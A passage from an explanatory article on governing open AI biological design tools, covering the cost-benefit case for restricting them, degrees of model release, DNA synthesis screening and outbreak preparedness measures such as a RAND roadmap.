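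150 / (1,000 × 0.05) = 300%.

At that cost, the restriction would be justified only if the tool had a 300% chance of being dangerous, which is impossible, so no test result could justify it. The measure no longer works here, even though the evidence is as good as before.

"Open" covers different degrees of release. Epoch AI found that about 58% of the models in its catalogue come with public code for running them, but only 23% with the trained parameters. A developer who keeps the parameters private still has some control over access, but less if the training data are public, because a skilled person with enough computing power can then train an equivalent model. Many biological models are small enough to make this affordable.

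A developer who has released everything can still keep the next version on its own servers and watch for unusual requests. Many legitimate users will move to the new version if it is better and easier to use, but people who want to avoid attention will keep using the old one. Companies that run AI agents can also make them refuse to operate an open biological tool for a suspicious purpose. This does not stop someone who can use the tool unaided or who has an agent without such restrictions.

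The remaining measures do not depend on the tool. Many designs can't be turned into a physical product unless someone orders synthetic DNA, and the companies that sell it can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and verify their customers. No American law required them to do so in early 2026, according to Transformer, but two senators had introduced a bill that would.

Governments can also improve their ability to detect and respond to outbreaks. In August 2026 RAND published a roadmap of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the measures include protecting biological tools and datasets, disrupting access to the materials for a weapon, and strengthening public health, partly as a deterrent.

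These measures need less evidence about any particular tool, because they also protect against attackers who use a different tool or no AI, and outbreak detection and vaccines help with natural diseases too. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher whom Transformer interviewed, thinks the vast majority of what governments should do to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. An assessment can still help them decide where to start. For example, if several Red tools produce sequences that current screening lists would miss, the government has a reason to improve screening without first working out which tool is most dangerous.
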